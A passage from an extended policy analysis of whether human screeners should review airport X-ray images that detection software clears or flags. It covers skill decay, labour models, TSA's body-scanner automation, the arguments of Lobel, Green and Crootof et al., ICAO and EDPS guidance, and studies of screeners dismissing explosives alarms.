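The numbers come from chosen parameters rather than measurements of real staff. Over a long run that included failures, the organisation with the best checker still missed 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest missed 15.0%. A better checker can therefore be worth the loss of skill if errors are equally likely at all times. That loss is much more dangerous if an attacker can wait for the software to fail, because the organisation with the best checker would then miss 78.5% of errors at first.

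A better checker does not always make human skill less valuable, because some tools are more useful to experts. In the model, this can happen when the permitted false alarm rate is below about 2.3% and the system detects fewer than half of the errors. People can also keep their skills if training replaces the practice they lose. If people contributed only when the checker failed, improving it would not by itself reduce the value of their skill.

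The model applies most directly when a screener views every image with the software as an aid, because both then contribute to the same decision. Looking at images on which the software has already drawn boxes may be poor practice for working without them. Requiring screeners to view every image therefore doesn't guarantee that they keep the skill they would need if the software failed. They would also need to practise with the boxes switched off.

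Evidence from other professions suggests that skills may weaken without regular practice. In a colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort might explain part of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did. Neither study measured how quickly airport screeners lose the ability to read ordinary images.

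Regulators in other fields require regular practice without making people do all the work by hand. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they return, and every operator takes an operating test each year. Airports could likewise set regular periods when screeners view every image without the software's marks, and test them with threat image projection.

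Gan and Gan would set the amount of practice by the hit rate that staff need to achieve, rather than by hours worked. They measure ability with a standard index:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z is the inverse of Φ. At a false alarm rate of 5%, staff who detect half of the errors have a d′ of 1.645, and detecting 90% requires a d′ of 2.926. In the example, this takes about 3.4 times as much trained skill. A test with 100 threat images and 100 harmless ones estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so it could reveal a large shortfall but not a small decline from one period to the next.

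Staff must have this skill before a failure, because new training takes time to work. If a tenth of the skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to work, the organisation must start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs. In the simulation, guaranteeing a hit rate of at least 50% during any failure added nothing to the cost with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one.

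An airport has other ways to cope with a failure. In the simulation, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% increased the least prepared organisation's hit rate from 21.5% to 50.6%. At a checkpoint, this would mean searching many more bags by hand. The airport could also close the affected lanes until the software worked again, though queues would be longer.

These preparations help only once someone knows the software has failed. If an update made it worse at recognising some weapon and nobody noticed, even very skilled screeners could not help unless they saw the bags it cleared. Practising on real passenger bags would also partly solve this problem, because screeners would check a sample of cleared bags while keeping up their skills.

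## The case for letting the machine clear bags alone

Opponents of mandatory human review think that when the software raises no alarm, a bag should go through without a person looking at its image. They usually still want screeners at the checkpoint, but dealing with alarms, searches and passengers instead of looking at thousands of images of harmless bags.

One reason to let the software clear bags alone is that its consistency makes it easier to test than a human screener, though the same consistency could help an attacker who finds a gap. If a laboratory measures the software's hit rate, the result applies to every lane that runs the same version on the same kind of scanner, at least for the threats in the test, while a screener's score applies only to that screener. Engineers can also run stored images through a new version to see which decisions change, but nobody can repeat a screener's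 first look at a bag.

Screening bags is also tedious. In Uniting Aviation, Bruno Faviero, co-founder of the software maker Synapse Technology, cites research in which screeners' performance began to decline after ten minutes. He also mentions airports where staff turnover reached 30% to 80% over five years. Faviero had software to sell, but these are fair reasons to want screeners to view fewer images.

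He says the software needs less than 0.2 seconds per image. That speed shortens the queue only if viewing images is the slowest step at the checkpoint. If passengers are slow to unpack, or the search table is full, faster analysis makes little difference.

Letting screeners focus on suspicious bags is a better argument for automatic clearing than speed. The trade publication HSToday points out that automatic clearing already lets officers concentrate on a very small share of bags in hold baggage screening. At the hypothetical airport described earlier, a flagged bag was 81 times as likely to contain a threat as a cleared one, so a minute spent on a flagged bag is much more useful. But if an airport uses the freed time to employ fewer screeners, flagged bags get no extra attention, and the airport cannot count that time as a security gain as well as a labour saving.

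With automatic clearing, there is also no stranger looking at the image of a passenger's belongings. Few passengers seem to mind this much for bags, but privacy was the deciding reason for having software instead of people read body scanner images.

### Lobel's argument for a right to automation

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, observes in *Automation Rights* (2024) that lawmakers are most inclined to require a human in the loop when the stakes are high. But human error also does the most harm in these decisions, so a machine that performed better would do the most good there. She wants the law to allow automation in such cases, sometimes to require it, and in certain circumstances to prohibit human intervention.

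Her argument depends on comparing the machine with the people who do the job now. She thinks lawmakers instead judge the machine by its failures alone, partly because people favour the way things are already done and overestimate their own performance. She proposes six comparisons, which fit cabin baggage quite well.

| Lobel's comparison | Software that clears bags | A screener who views every image |
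|---|---|---|
| Performance | Laboratories can measure it for one version and scanner | Tests can measure it, but it varies between people and shifts |
| Scale | Many lanes can run the same approved version | Each airport must recruit, train and certify staff |
| Explanation | A box on the image, usually without a reason | A reason, though perhaps not the real cause of the decision |
| Tracing failures | Engineers can rerun a stored image | Investigators can question the screener but cannot repeat the first look |
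| Improvement | One update can improve every lane, after testing | A warning can reach staff within a day, but skill takes practice |
| Liability | The maker, the airport and the authority that approved it | The screener and the employer |

Lobel also wants to keep job losses separate from the question of whether a machine is safe. This distinction is useful for screening because neither a union's interest in jobs nor a manufacturer's interest in sales determines whether human review is effective or the software is reliable.

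Her evidence applies less well to bag screening than her method does. For road vehicles, she cites a government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. This shows how much room there is for improvement, but it leaves out the crashes that software would cause. A proper comparison needs the crash rates of human drivers and software on similar roads. Those rates can be measured because people notice crashes, whereas if a screener or a program misses a knife that the passenger never uses, probably nobody finds out.

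To compare screening arrangements, airports have to plant threats themselves. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 90% hit rate from an 80% one takes about 200 threat bags per arrangement, which is manageable. If an airport waited for real threats at one per million bags, it would have to screen about 200 million bags per arrangement, and it still wouldn't know about the threats it missed.

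Lobel's aviation example is the autopilot. International rules let aircraft fly as close as 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control. This is a good example of people accepting automation where an error could be disastrous. But the pilots remain in the cockpit and can see from the instruments whether the aircraft is holding its altitude, while no instrument at a checkpoint shows that the software has cleared a dangerous bag.

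Some of her other examples support using software to assist people rather than replace them. In the child welfare study she cites, algorithmic tools improved the work of caseworkers who continued to investigate possible abuse. At a checkpoint, the equivalent would be a screener who views every image with the software's marks on it.

None of these examples involves an opponent who studies the system to find a way around it. An attacker may avoid the items that the software detects well, so a high average hit rate on known items is weaker evidence in security than in medicine. This doesn't automatically favour human review, since an attacker can also exploit tired screeners or busy periods.

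Lobel's principle is therefore stronger than her evidence. If automated clearing performs better in fair tests, a rule that requires human viewing needs some other justification. But her case depends on the machine outperforming people, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does in Europe, where the required detection rates for cabin bag software are secret. A ban on human intervention would need even stronger evidence, showing that adding a person makes the combined result worse.

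She also writes that virtually no laws mandate automation where evidence shows it to be the safest choice. The US Congress did mandate it for airport body scanners in 2012, but mainly to protect privacy rather than because software had proved safer.

### How software replaced the officers who viewed body scans

TSA began using body scanners in 2008 because metal detectors cannot find non-metallic explosives. The agency sped up the programme after a man tried to blow up a flight to the United States on 25 December 2009. Some scanners used millimetre waves, a kind of radio wave, and others used weak X-rays reflected from the body, known as backscatter. Both produced revealing images. An officer in a separate room, who could not see the passengers, examined each image and told colleagues at the checkpoint whether to search that passenger.

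Software could already do this job, but not well enough for TSA. Defense Daily's *ATR Capability for Body Imagers Still High on False Alarms* reports that Amsterdam's Schiphol airport was getting 70% to 80% false or nuisance alarms with the software. Robin Kane, then head of TSA's security technology programmes, considered this unacceptable for American checkpoints.

TSA began testing such software at Las Vegas on 1 February 2011, with Atlanta and Washington National to follow (TSA, 2011). The program analysed the scan and marked any suspect area on a generic outline of a person, which the passenger could also see on a monitor. In July, TSA announced a wider rollout. According to *TSA Full-Body Scanners* (Forer, 2011), it had about 500 scanners at 78 airports and planned to upgrade 241 millimetre-wave machines at 40 of those airports. Defense Media Network gives the cost of the software change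 as $2.7 million.

Civil liberties groups had reason to welcome automated body scanning, even though they often oppose automated decisions by the state, because the problem for passengers had been the human reviewer. In *TSA Scanners Start Moving From Naked Bodies to Stick-Figure Outlines*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2011) called the change a significant improvement for privacy.

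Congress then made the software compulsory from 1 June 2012. The law let TSA postpone the deadline if the software needed more testing or was not substantially as effective as the earlier system, and TSA extended it by a year. Rapiscan, which made the backscatter machines, could not supply suitable software in time. TSA's *Rapiscan Backscatter Contract Terminated* (2013) announced in January that the company would remove its scanners. The last non-compliant machines were gone by 16 May. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *TSA "Unplugs, Boxes Up, and Ships Back" X-Ray Body Scanners* (2013) attributes their removal to Congress and the center's own lawsuits.

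There is much less public evidence on detection. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), the final rule on body scanners, TSA said it believed the software's detection was "commensurate" with an officer's review and that the software was probably faster, but it gave no figures for either claim. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had compared the two systems, but the public version of its *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) omits the detection results.

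One rough figure for speed comes from a TSA official, who said the millimetre-wave scanners processed passengers in about half the time Rapiscan's took, according to a news story reposted as Infowarrior's *TSA removing Rapiscan machines from airports*. The scanners also differed in their hardware, so the software does not explain all of the time saved.

### Fewer viewers but more false alarms

The software eliminated the job of the officer in the viewing room, but some of the work moved to the checkpoint. GAO found that scanners with the software had a higher false alarm rate in laboratory tests than scanners whose images officers examined, and an alarm normally leads to a pat-down of the marked area.

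By a rough calculation, removing one viewer from a scanner would save no labour if the software sent an additional 30% of passengers to be searched. The TSA rule that EPIC challenged in court in 2016 mentions an earlier estimate of 80 seconds to pat down a passenger who declines the scanner. At that rate, removing the viewer frees enough time for 45 pat-downs an hour, which is 30% of passengers if the scanner handles 150 an hour. Patting down one marked area should take less than 80 seconds, so the real threshold is probably higher.

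TSA told GAO that the false alarms could increase annual staffing costs, but TSA had not studied the effect. GAO recommended that TSA collect the data needed to do so. GAO (2014) lists this recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented".

The available staffing figures do not show how the software affected staffing. Before the change, TSA estimated three full-time equivalents per scanner, according to Business Travel News' *GAO Cites DHS Rush To Roll Out Advanced Passenger Screening Systems*. Afterwards, its procedures required three officers at a lane: one to instruct passengers, and a man and a woman to operate the scanner and carry out searches. A full-time equivalent measures paid hours, whereas the later figure counts people on duty at one time, so the matching numbers do not show that staffing stayed the same. TSA's estimate of annual personnel costs also fell, from $216 million in its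 2013 proposal to $117 million in the 2016 rule, but the agency had changed how it counted officers' hours, so the drop does not measure the software's effect either.

GAO's 2014 report found higher false alarm rates for overweight passengers and for people wearing turbans or wigs. Consistent software can inconvenience the same people on every trip.

TSA finished installing a new body-scanner algorithm in June 2023, twelve years after the original rollout. *Role of Technology in Aviation Security* (Gould and Wilson, 2023), testimony to Congress by two TSA officials, states that the algorithm reduced the need for pat-downs by 50%. Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective* reports Gould as saying that it lowered the false alarm rate by 50%. These are different measures, because some pat-downs follow alarms on objects that passengers really are carrying.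 Both are TSA's own figures, and neither includes the rates before and after, which matter because a fall from 60% to 30% would avoid three times as many pat-downs as a fall from 20% to 10%.

GAO told the same hearing that officers at all four airports it visited had seen the scanners often alarm on certain passengers, including transgender people and those with religious headwear or some hairstyles. GAO gathered these accounts before the new algorithm was fully installed, so they do not show whether it helped.

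Experience with body scanners is encouraging for automated cabin baggage screening in one respect, because a large public agency stopped having people view the images, kept people to resolve alarms, and later reduced false alarms. This does not show that the software caught more threats. Bag screening is also harder to automate in some ways, because the contents of bags vary much more than the outline of a human body.

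The switch to automated passenger screening was also hard to undo. According to TSA, newer scanners cannot create an image of the passenger, so the agency could not simply put officers back in the viewing room. Cabin baggage scanners still make images, so an airport with enough screeners can go back to viewing all of them if the software performs poorly. Automated clearing is therefore easier to reverse for bags than it was for passengers.

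### How much labour a review requirement takes back

For cabin baggage, a simple model gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose that 200 trays an hour pass through a lane and a screener needs 8 seconds per image. Viewing everything takes 1,600 seconds of each hour, or 0.44 of a screener. Now suppose that the screener sees only the 20% of images with an alarm but spends 15 seconds on each. This takes 600 seconds, or 0.17 of a screener. In general:

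screeners saved per lane = N(t − as) / 3,600

N is the number of trays an hour, t is the seconds per image when a screener views every image, a is the share of images with an alarm, and s is the seconds per alarmed image. Over ten lanes, requiring screeners to view every image raises the workload from about 1.7 screeners to 4.4. The saving depends heavily on the alarm rate.

| Share of images with an alarm | Screeners needed for ten lanes, alarms only | Saved compared with viewing everything (4.44) |
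|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.42 | 4.03 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 3.61 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 40% | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| 53% | 4.44 | 0 |
| 60% | 5.00 | −0.56 |

The model keeps the average viewing time at 8 seconds when a screener views every image, with no added time for alarms. This is reasonable for a comparison with a lane where the screen shows no alarms. If the software runs in both arrangements and each alarm takes 15 seconds in both, viewing the other 80% of images requires 3.6 more screeners across ten lanes. The saving still shrinks as alarms increase, but it reaches zero only when every bag sets off an alarm.

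If each lane has its own screener, a lane that needs only 0.17 of a person still takes up a whole one. Letting the machine clear bags alone then saves labor only if that person can do something else between alarms. Pooling the images solves this. According to an ICAO presentation on Schiphol's remote viewing, analysts there review images from any lane continuously, without the idle time of a screener tied to one machine. When it gets busy, the airport can add an analyst instead of opening another lane.

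With pooled images, 4.4 screeners' worth of work requires at least five screens and 1.7 requires two. If each screener spends 20 minutes at the screen and then 10 minutes away, the airport needs about eight people in the first case and three in the second. It would need a few more in either case to handle sudden peaks.

Extra bag searches can easily cancel the time saved. In the 20% example, alarm-only viewing saves 1,000 seconds per lane each hour. If a bag search takes two minutes, about eight more searches an hour, only 4% of the trays, would use up that time. An airport that must send every explosives alarm to another check could therefore end up needing more staff overall.

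The airport could also keep the same number of screeners and give them more time for each alarmed image. The 16,000 seconds that screeners on ten lanes spend viewing every image would allow 40 seconds for each of the 400 alarmed images, instead of 15. This version of automated clearing best fits the argument about attention, but it saves no labour at the screens.

### What suppliers and airports report

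Supplier figures tend to fall at the favourable end of the table. Faviero estimates in Uniting Aviation that a person needs to view less than 5% of bags, which would mean about 0.4 of a screener for ten lanes. But his figure leaves out bags that the software sends directly to a search, so it isn't the total alarm rate. The explosive detection systems described by Huegli and colleagues had false alarm rates of 6% to 20%, not counting any alarms for weapons.

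Faviero also reports false alarm rates as low as 0.2% for sharp objects, which are just one kind of item. A program that looked for ten kinds, each with a separate 0.2% false alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 2% of bags, which would still be a very good result. He equates 0.2% with about one to three false alarms an hour, which implies 500 to 1,500 images an hour. In a lane that screens 200 trays an hour, it would mean one false alarm every two and a half hours.

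Automation can save time even if a screener still views every image. Faviero writes that in one country, where 10% of bags contained lighters, software took over the search for them and saved screeners several seconds per image. This figure also comes from a supplier, but the idea is sensible because screeners could spend less time on a common, minor item and more on dangerous ones.

Airports have been positive but less specific. Passenger Terminal Today, a trade magazine, quotes Fred de Winter, a senior security manager at Schiphol, as saying that results from a project with the software company Pangiam gave the airport "great confidence" ahead of trials at its checkpoints. This is a partner's opinion, not a measurement of image reviews avoided or staff hours saved. The magazine's report on the approval of Smiths Detection's software gives no performance figures.

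Independent figures for the labour saved in alarm-only cabin lanes are hard to find. A useful trial would compare the same lanes before and after the change, recording images viewed, bags searched, staff hours and passengers screened per hour.

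## The case for assigning human review by evidence

Until someone runs such a trial, regulators have to guess whether a screener who views every image improves the result. A blanket duty to review and a blanket exemption both rest on that guess. Supporters of a third position want anyone who adds a person to a screening decision, or removes one, to first show what that person achieves. The evidence may differ between tasks in the same lane. An airport might find good evidence for letting screeners clear weapons alarms on screen but none for having them check bags that the software cleared, or the reverse.

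### Green's argument against untested oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, makes a detailed case for this view, although he writes about government algorithms in general, not airports. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some ban fully automated decisions, some emphasize that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

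All of these policies rely on officials to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green objects that policymakers assumed people could do this, while research suggests that they often can't. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they are often wrong to do so. The university's Ford School (2025) reported that he still attributed poor oversight partly to overseers' many cases and tight schedules.

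If oversight catches few errors, the algorithm's faults remain, but the agency can present an official as the safeguard. Green argues that this makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when it fails. An ineffective oversight rule could therefore be worse than none if, without it, the agency would have had to fix the algorithm or give it up. European authorities required testing of APID software before it could replace the screener, which fits Green's view of the incentives, but one case is not enough to show that agencies generally behave this way.

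How many errors people catch also depends on the task. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong without human review and 44% were wrong with it. Review clearly helped, but many errors remained, so both defenders of human review and Green could cite this case. Like an alarm check at an airport, the audit covered only what the machine flagged, so it does not show how much fraud the system missed.

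The value of a human check is easier to measure in airport screening than in most of the decisions that worry Green. Officials who allocate welfare or recommend a prison sentence may reasonably disagree about the right answer, but whether a bag contains a knife is a question of fact, and a tester who packed the bag knows the answer.

### What an agency would have to prove

Green proposes two stages before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision. The agency must first justify using the algorithm for that decision and produce empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then be able to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency needs approval to go ahead. The agency must keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

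For a cabin lane, this would mean testing the software alone and then with the proposed human check. If screeners will clear alarms, the agency would have to show how many searches they avoid and how many real threats they wrongly release. If screeners will view bags the software has cleared, the agency would have to show how many missed threats they find and how many harmless bags they stop.

Under Green's proposal, even without proof that a screener helps, the agency would have to show that the software was good enough on its own before the airport could run it without a screener. This test is harder to pass than Lobel's, which compares the machine with the people who do the job now, because a machine could outperform tired screeners and still be too poor to use.

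### Nine roles for a person in the loop

An agency can test a human check only if it knows what the check is for. Crootof and her co-authors, three American law professors, criticize policymakers for rarely specifying this purpose. They trace the problem to a habit of assigning people and machines the tasks each does well, which goes back to a 1951 list for air traffic control. The list is partly right, but it encourages policymakers to assume that a person and a machine will combine their strengths, when they can just as easily combine their weaknesses.

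Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a person might fill. The applications to a checkpoint in this table are illustrations.

| Role | What a screener would do | What the screener would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Clear a false alarm, catch a missed weapon, or allow for a mechanic's authorised tools | Power to change the result, and an image that reveals the error |
| Resilience | Take over when the software fails | Practice at reading ordinary images |
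| Justification | Tell passengers why their bags need a search | Knowledge of what the software marked and why |
| Dignity | Treat the passenger as a person and listen | Contact with the passenger |
| Accountability | Answer for a wrong decision | Power, information, judgement and time |
| Stand-in | Reassure the public that somebody is watching | Little more than presence |
| Friction | Slow down the lane, or the spread of the software | Authority to hold bags back |
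| Job protection ("warm body") | Remain employed | Presence |
| Interface | Pass on instructions and results | Clear information from the software |

A reviewer who is effective in one role can be of little use in another. A screener in a remote viewing room may be excellent at spotting weapons but cannot talk to the passenger. An officer at the search table can explain the search and listen to the passenger, but never sees the bags that weren't pulled aside. A screener who works only on alarms may become very good at clearing them and still be a poor backup when the software fails.

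The roles of human review can also conflict. The dignity argument depends on people preferring to be judged by a human rather than a machine, but passengers in the early body scanners objected to having a person view their scans. Friction makes sense in financial trading, where requiring human approval can prevent a program from making thousands of trades in an instant. At a checkpoint, it mostly lengthens the queue, which puts pressure on screeners and leaves them less time to correct errors. A review requirement might usefully slow the spread of new software while authorities test it, but it should end when testing is complete.

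A reviewer's job has to meet the most requirements when its purpose is accountability. Crootof and colleagues adopt the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure. A screener might become one after clearing an explosives alarm that they could not judge well from the image. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) applies the same term to people who must supervise AI agents without the authority or resources to do it well.

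Blaming the operator can also leave a design fault uncorrected. In 2017, ten sailors died when the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, and the display identified the station in text too small for them to notice. Crootof and colleagues write that the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on other destroyers.

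### What ICAO and the EDPS ask of designers

Two official documents from 2025 give designers similar advice. ICAO's human factors toolkit is about aviation security. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* deals mainly with decisions about individuals and comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

ICAO wants airports to define which decisions the machine makes, which the screener makes, and who has authority over each. The EDPS warns that formal authority may have little effect in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Screeners could end up in the same position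 if their supervisor questioned every alarm they cleared, because they would learn to send every bag that triggers an alarm to search, even though they had the right to clear it.

Screeners also need time to use their authority. The EDPS says operators need enough time to assess a decision and step in. In the ten-lane example, an airport that planned for screeners to view only alarms would have 6,000 seconds of viewing time an hour, equivalent to about 1.7 screeners. If a regulator then required them to view all 2,000 images an hour and the airport added no staff, they would have three seconds for each. ICAO notes that clearing an item can be easier than rejecting it, so a rushed screener might well let more through.

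Both documents call for training on the machine's limits. ICAO's sample course covers what the algorithm can detect, its false alarms, the meaning of the boxes on the screen, and what to do if the equipment fails. Screeners should have significant time to practise on realistic images away from the checkpoint before they continue on the job. The EDPS also favours showing them examples of the system's mistakes, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. In security screening, however, teaching staff what the software misses makes that information more likely to leak. Trainers could limit the risk by using general types of error or faults that the maker has already corrected.

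The EDPS also suggests having operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's, where time allows. At a checkpoint, this would mean showing the screener the image without boxes first. That would probably take too long for every bag, but an airport could do it for a sample and find out how often screeners change their minds after seeing the boxes.

To prepare for failures, ICAO advises airports to teach staff the equipment's alarm messages and failure modes. Staff should also keep up skills they rarely use, such as full hand searches where body scanners normally do the work. The EDPS wants the machine to stop or hand over control when it meets conditions it cannot handle, but warns against assuming that it will. An EDS already does part of this, but APID software may clear an unfamiliar object without warning.

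None of this establishes how well a screener will perform. ICAO's checklist recommends trials "where possible", but sets no minimum viewing time or hit rate. The EDPS says more firmly that evidence must drive the design of human oversight, and it wants standard measures of whether oversight works. One obvious measure is how often people agree with the machine, but this is hard to interpret. In 95% of cases, Spanish police followed an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which could mean that the algorithm was good or that officers approved its results without much thought. Threat image projection avoids this problem because the airport knows which images contain a threat. The EDPS recommends it as one way to keep human overseers alert.

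Crootof and colleagues explain that American railway regulation requires companies to document their assumptions about human performance so that these can later be compared with experience in service. A screening regulator could similarly require an airport to state, for example, that screeners will catch half of the weapons the software misses, and then check whether they do.

### Secrecy, software updates and delay

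The most obvious difficulty is that test results could help an attacker. Even ICAO's explanation of the alarm boxes is in a restricted manual, and the EU does not publish its detection standards for APID software. The public review that Green wants cannot work in the usual way if the evidence is secret.

Independent auditors with security clearance could examine the secret results and publish the number of tests, the arrangements compared, and whether the human check improved detection, without naming items or giving hit rates. GAO's comparison of body scanners shows that outside auditors can get such data. This is weaker than Green's proposal because the public would still have to trust the auditors, but it is much better than trusting the agency that wrote the rule.

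Evidence for human review can also become outdated when the software changes. Suppose a laboratory has 200 threat images, and the current software misses 20 of them. Screeners catch 10 of those 20, which raises the hit rate from 90% to 95%. An update then reduces the software's misses to 10, but these images are harder, and screeners catch only two. Review now raises the hit rate from 95% to 96%. Its benefit has fallen from five percentage points to one, even though the screeners are no worse, and they may wrongly stop about as many harmless bags as before.

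The laboratory does not need to repeat the whole study after each update. If screeners have already judged the full image set without boxes, engineers can run the new software on the same images and look up how screeners did on the ones it misses. This works because cleared images have no boxes on them. Judgements about alarms need fresh tests, because the boxes may have moved. The study also needs a larger image set, since 10 misses are too few for a reliable result. At a 95% hit rate, getting 100 misses takes about 2,000 threat images. The test would also need new images from time to time, or makers might tune the software to it.

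The third objection is that a duty to prove benefit could delay a safeguard that passengers need now. If an authority discovers that the software in use misses a weapon, it would be foolish to wait for a study before putting screeners back. Under an emergency exception, the authority could require review immediately, set an end date, and collect evidence in the meantime. The EU restored the liquid limit in 2024 without waiting for a trial, although it set no end date.

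Collecting the evidence need not take long. If threat image projection put a threat image in 2% of bags, ten lanes that together handle 2,000 bags an hour would produce 40 threat images an hour, or 2,000 in 50 hours of operation. Planning and approval would take longer, and European experts are still working out how projection should operate when screeners view only alarms.

A harder problem is what to do while nobody knows whether review helps. If the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a change, screeners will go on viewing cabin bags and machines will go on clearing hold baggage because they do so now. Lobel would recognise this as a bias towards existing practice. A regulator could avoid it by giving both kinds of rule an expiry date. Permission for software to clear bags alone and the requirement for screeners to view them would each lapse unless the responsible agency produced results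 to support it.

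## Whether a person and a machine together detect more than the machine alone

Human review can raise or lower a screening machine's hit rate, depending on which images people see and what they are allowed to do about them. The made-up machine from earlier has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If every alarm sends the bag to a search, and the search always finds what is there, the lane has the same two rates. For now, this example assumes that people's errors are independent of the machine's.

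Suppose screeners who can clear the machine's alarms on screen uphold 85% of the real alarms and 30% of the false ones. Suppose also that, among the bags the machine cleared, they catch 40% of the missed threats and stop 3% of the harmless bags. The table shows the results if screeners review only the alarms, only the cleared bags, or every image with the authority to overrule the machine either way.

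| Arrangement | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm goes to a search, nobody reviews | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Screeners may clear alarms | 76.5% | 3% | 2.60 |
| Screeners check cleared bags only | 94% | 12.7% | 2.70 |
| Screeners view everything and may overrule either way | 80.5% | 5.7% | 2.44 |

In the last row, screeners find four threats in every hundred that the machine missed, but they release 13.5 that it had caught. Even a perfect check of the cleared bags could not make up for that, because the machine misses only ten. Screeners who view everything match the machine's hit rate only if

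(1 − H)c = H(1 − u)

Here H is the machine's hit rate, c is the share of missed threats that screeners catch, and u is the share of real alarms that they uphold. If screeners catch 40% of the missed threats, they must uphold 95.6% of the real alarms for the combined system to detect as many threats as the machine alone. For a weaker machine with a 75% hit rate, they need to uphold only 86.7%.

Here d′ measures how well the whole system, rather than a person, tells dangerous bags from harmless ones, regardless of how readily it raises an alarm. The four values in the table are close together, so these hypothetical screeners mostly trade hits against false alarms. The manufacturer could make nearly the same trade by changing the machine's alarm threshold. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, the machine alone would catch about 75% of threats at a false alarm rate of 3%, compared with 76.5%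 with screeners clearing its alarms. A fair trial of human review should therefore also compare it with the same machine at a different alarm threshold.

The gain from checking cleared bags depends heavily on the assumption of independent errors. Something that makes a bag hard for the software, such as clutter, may make it hard for a person too. If the machine misses a share m of threats, a screener would miss a share h, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

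share missed by both = mh + ρ√(m(1 − m)h(1 − h))

In the example, m is 0.1 and h is 0.6. With no correlation, 6% of threats get past both the machine and the screener, which gives the 94% hit rate. A correlation of 0.1 lowers the hit rate to 92.5%, and a correlation of 0.2 lowers it to 91.1%, which removes almost three quarters of the gain. The correlation could also be negative. An EDS responds to materials and people respond mainly to shapes, so screeners might be better than usual at finding threats that an EDS misses.

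### Screeners who may dismiss an explosives alarm

The best-studied question is whether screeners should be able to clear an explosives alarm on screen. In two experiments, Hättenschwiler and colleagues compared on-screen clearing with an automated decision and with no explosives detection system (EDS). The screeners differed in experience and in familiarity with automated aids.

The automated decision produced the best detection but slightly more false alarms, which the researchers thought an airport could handle. Experienced screeners already detected one kind of explosive target well without help, and the explosives detection system (EDS) helped them only with a harder kind. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job detect both kinds.

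*Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (Sterchi, 2019), a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, appears to summarise the same study but distinguishes more sharply between harder and easier targets. The EDS improved detection of the harder targets only when screeners could not overrule it. With the easier targets, alarms that screeners could dismiss helped only inexperienced screeners.

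The EDS in that study worked from a single X-ray view. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) tested whether more modern equipment would do better. In a simulated task, 122 screeners looked for guns, knives and both kinds of explosive target. They saw each bag from two angles and could dismiss the alarms.

In CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), Hügli describes the study's three simulated machines. The first resembled the multi-view machines then in use, with a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The second was equally good at telling explosives from harmless materials but raised fewer alarms, with rates of 60% and 5%. The third imitated an airport that switches on its EDS for only a quarter of bags, chosen by risk, which reduced the rates to 21% and 5%.

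Screeners and machine together had a hit rate of 79% to 88% for the easier explosive targets, whichever machine they used. The machine's own hit rate mattered little because the screeners could recognise these targets themselves. When screeners used either of the two machines that raised fewer alarms, they raised the hit rate well above what the machine achieved alone.

The harder targets gave a very different result. Screeners working with the first machine dismissed about half of its real alarms, so they caught roughly 43% of the targets through alarms. Even if they also found all of the 14% that the machine missed, the total would be about 57%. The second machine would have caught 60% by itself. For these targets, an airport could have done at least as well by using a machine that alarms less often and searching every bag it flags. CASRA cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint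 could search every flagged bag at a 5% false alarm rate without slowing down.

Screeners using the first machine saved searches by dismissing most of its many false alarms. The joint false alarm rate of screener and machine was only a little higher than that of screeners without an EDS. Screeners also upheld real alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random.

Overall, screeners upheld 28% to 32% of alarms when 30% were real, and 48% when half were real, but they often upheld false alarms. The close match between these rates isn't by itself evidence of poor judgement, since a perfect screener would also uphold 30% of alarms if 30% were real.

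Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of a machine's alarms are real, and CASRA says screeners should be told to send every alarmed bag to a further check. Fewer than half of alarms are real almost everywhere in practice. Threat image projection and covert tests put simulated explosives in about 1% to 2% of images. At 1.5%, a machine with a 90% hit rate would need a false alarm rate below about 1.4% for half of its alarms to be on simulated or real explosives, even if it flagged projected images as reliably as real bags. Without the simulated threats, no plausible machine would come close to having half of its alarms be real.

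### A harder task makes the loss larger

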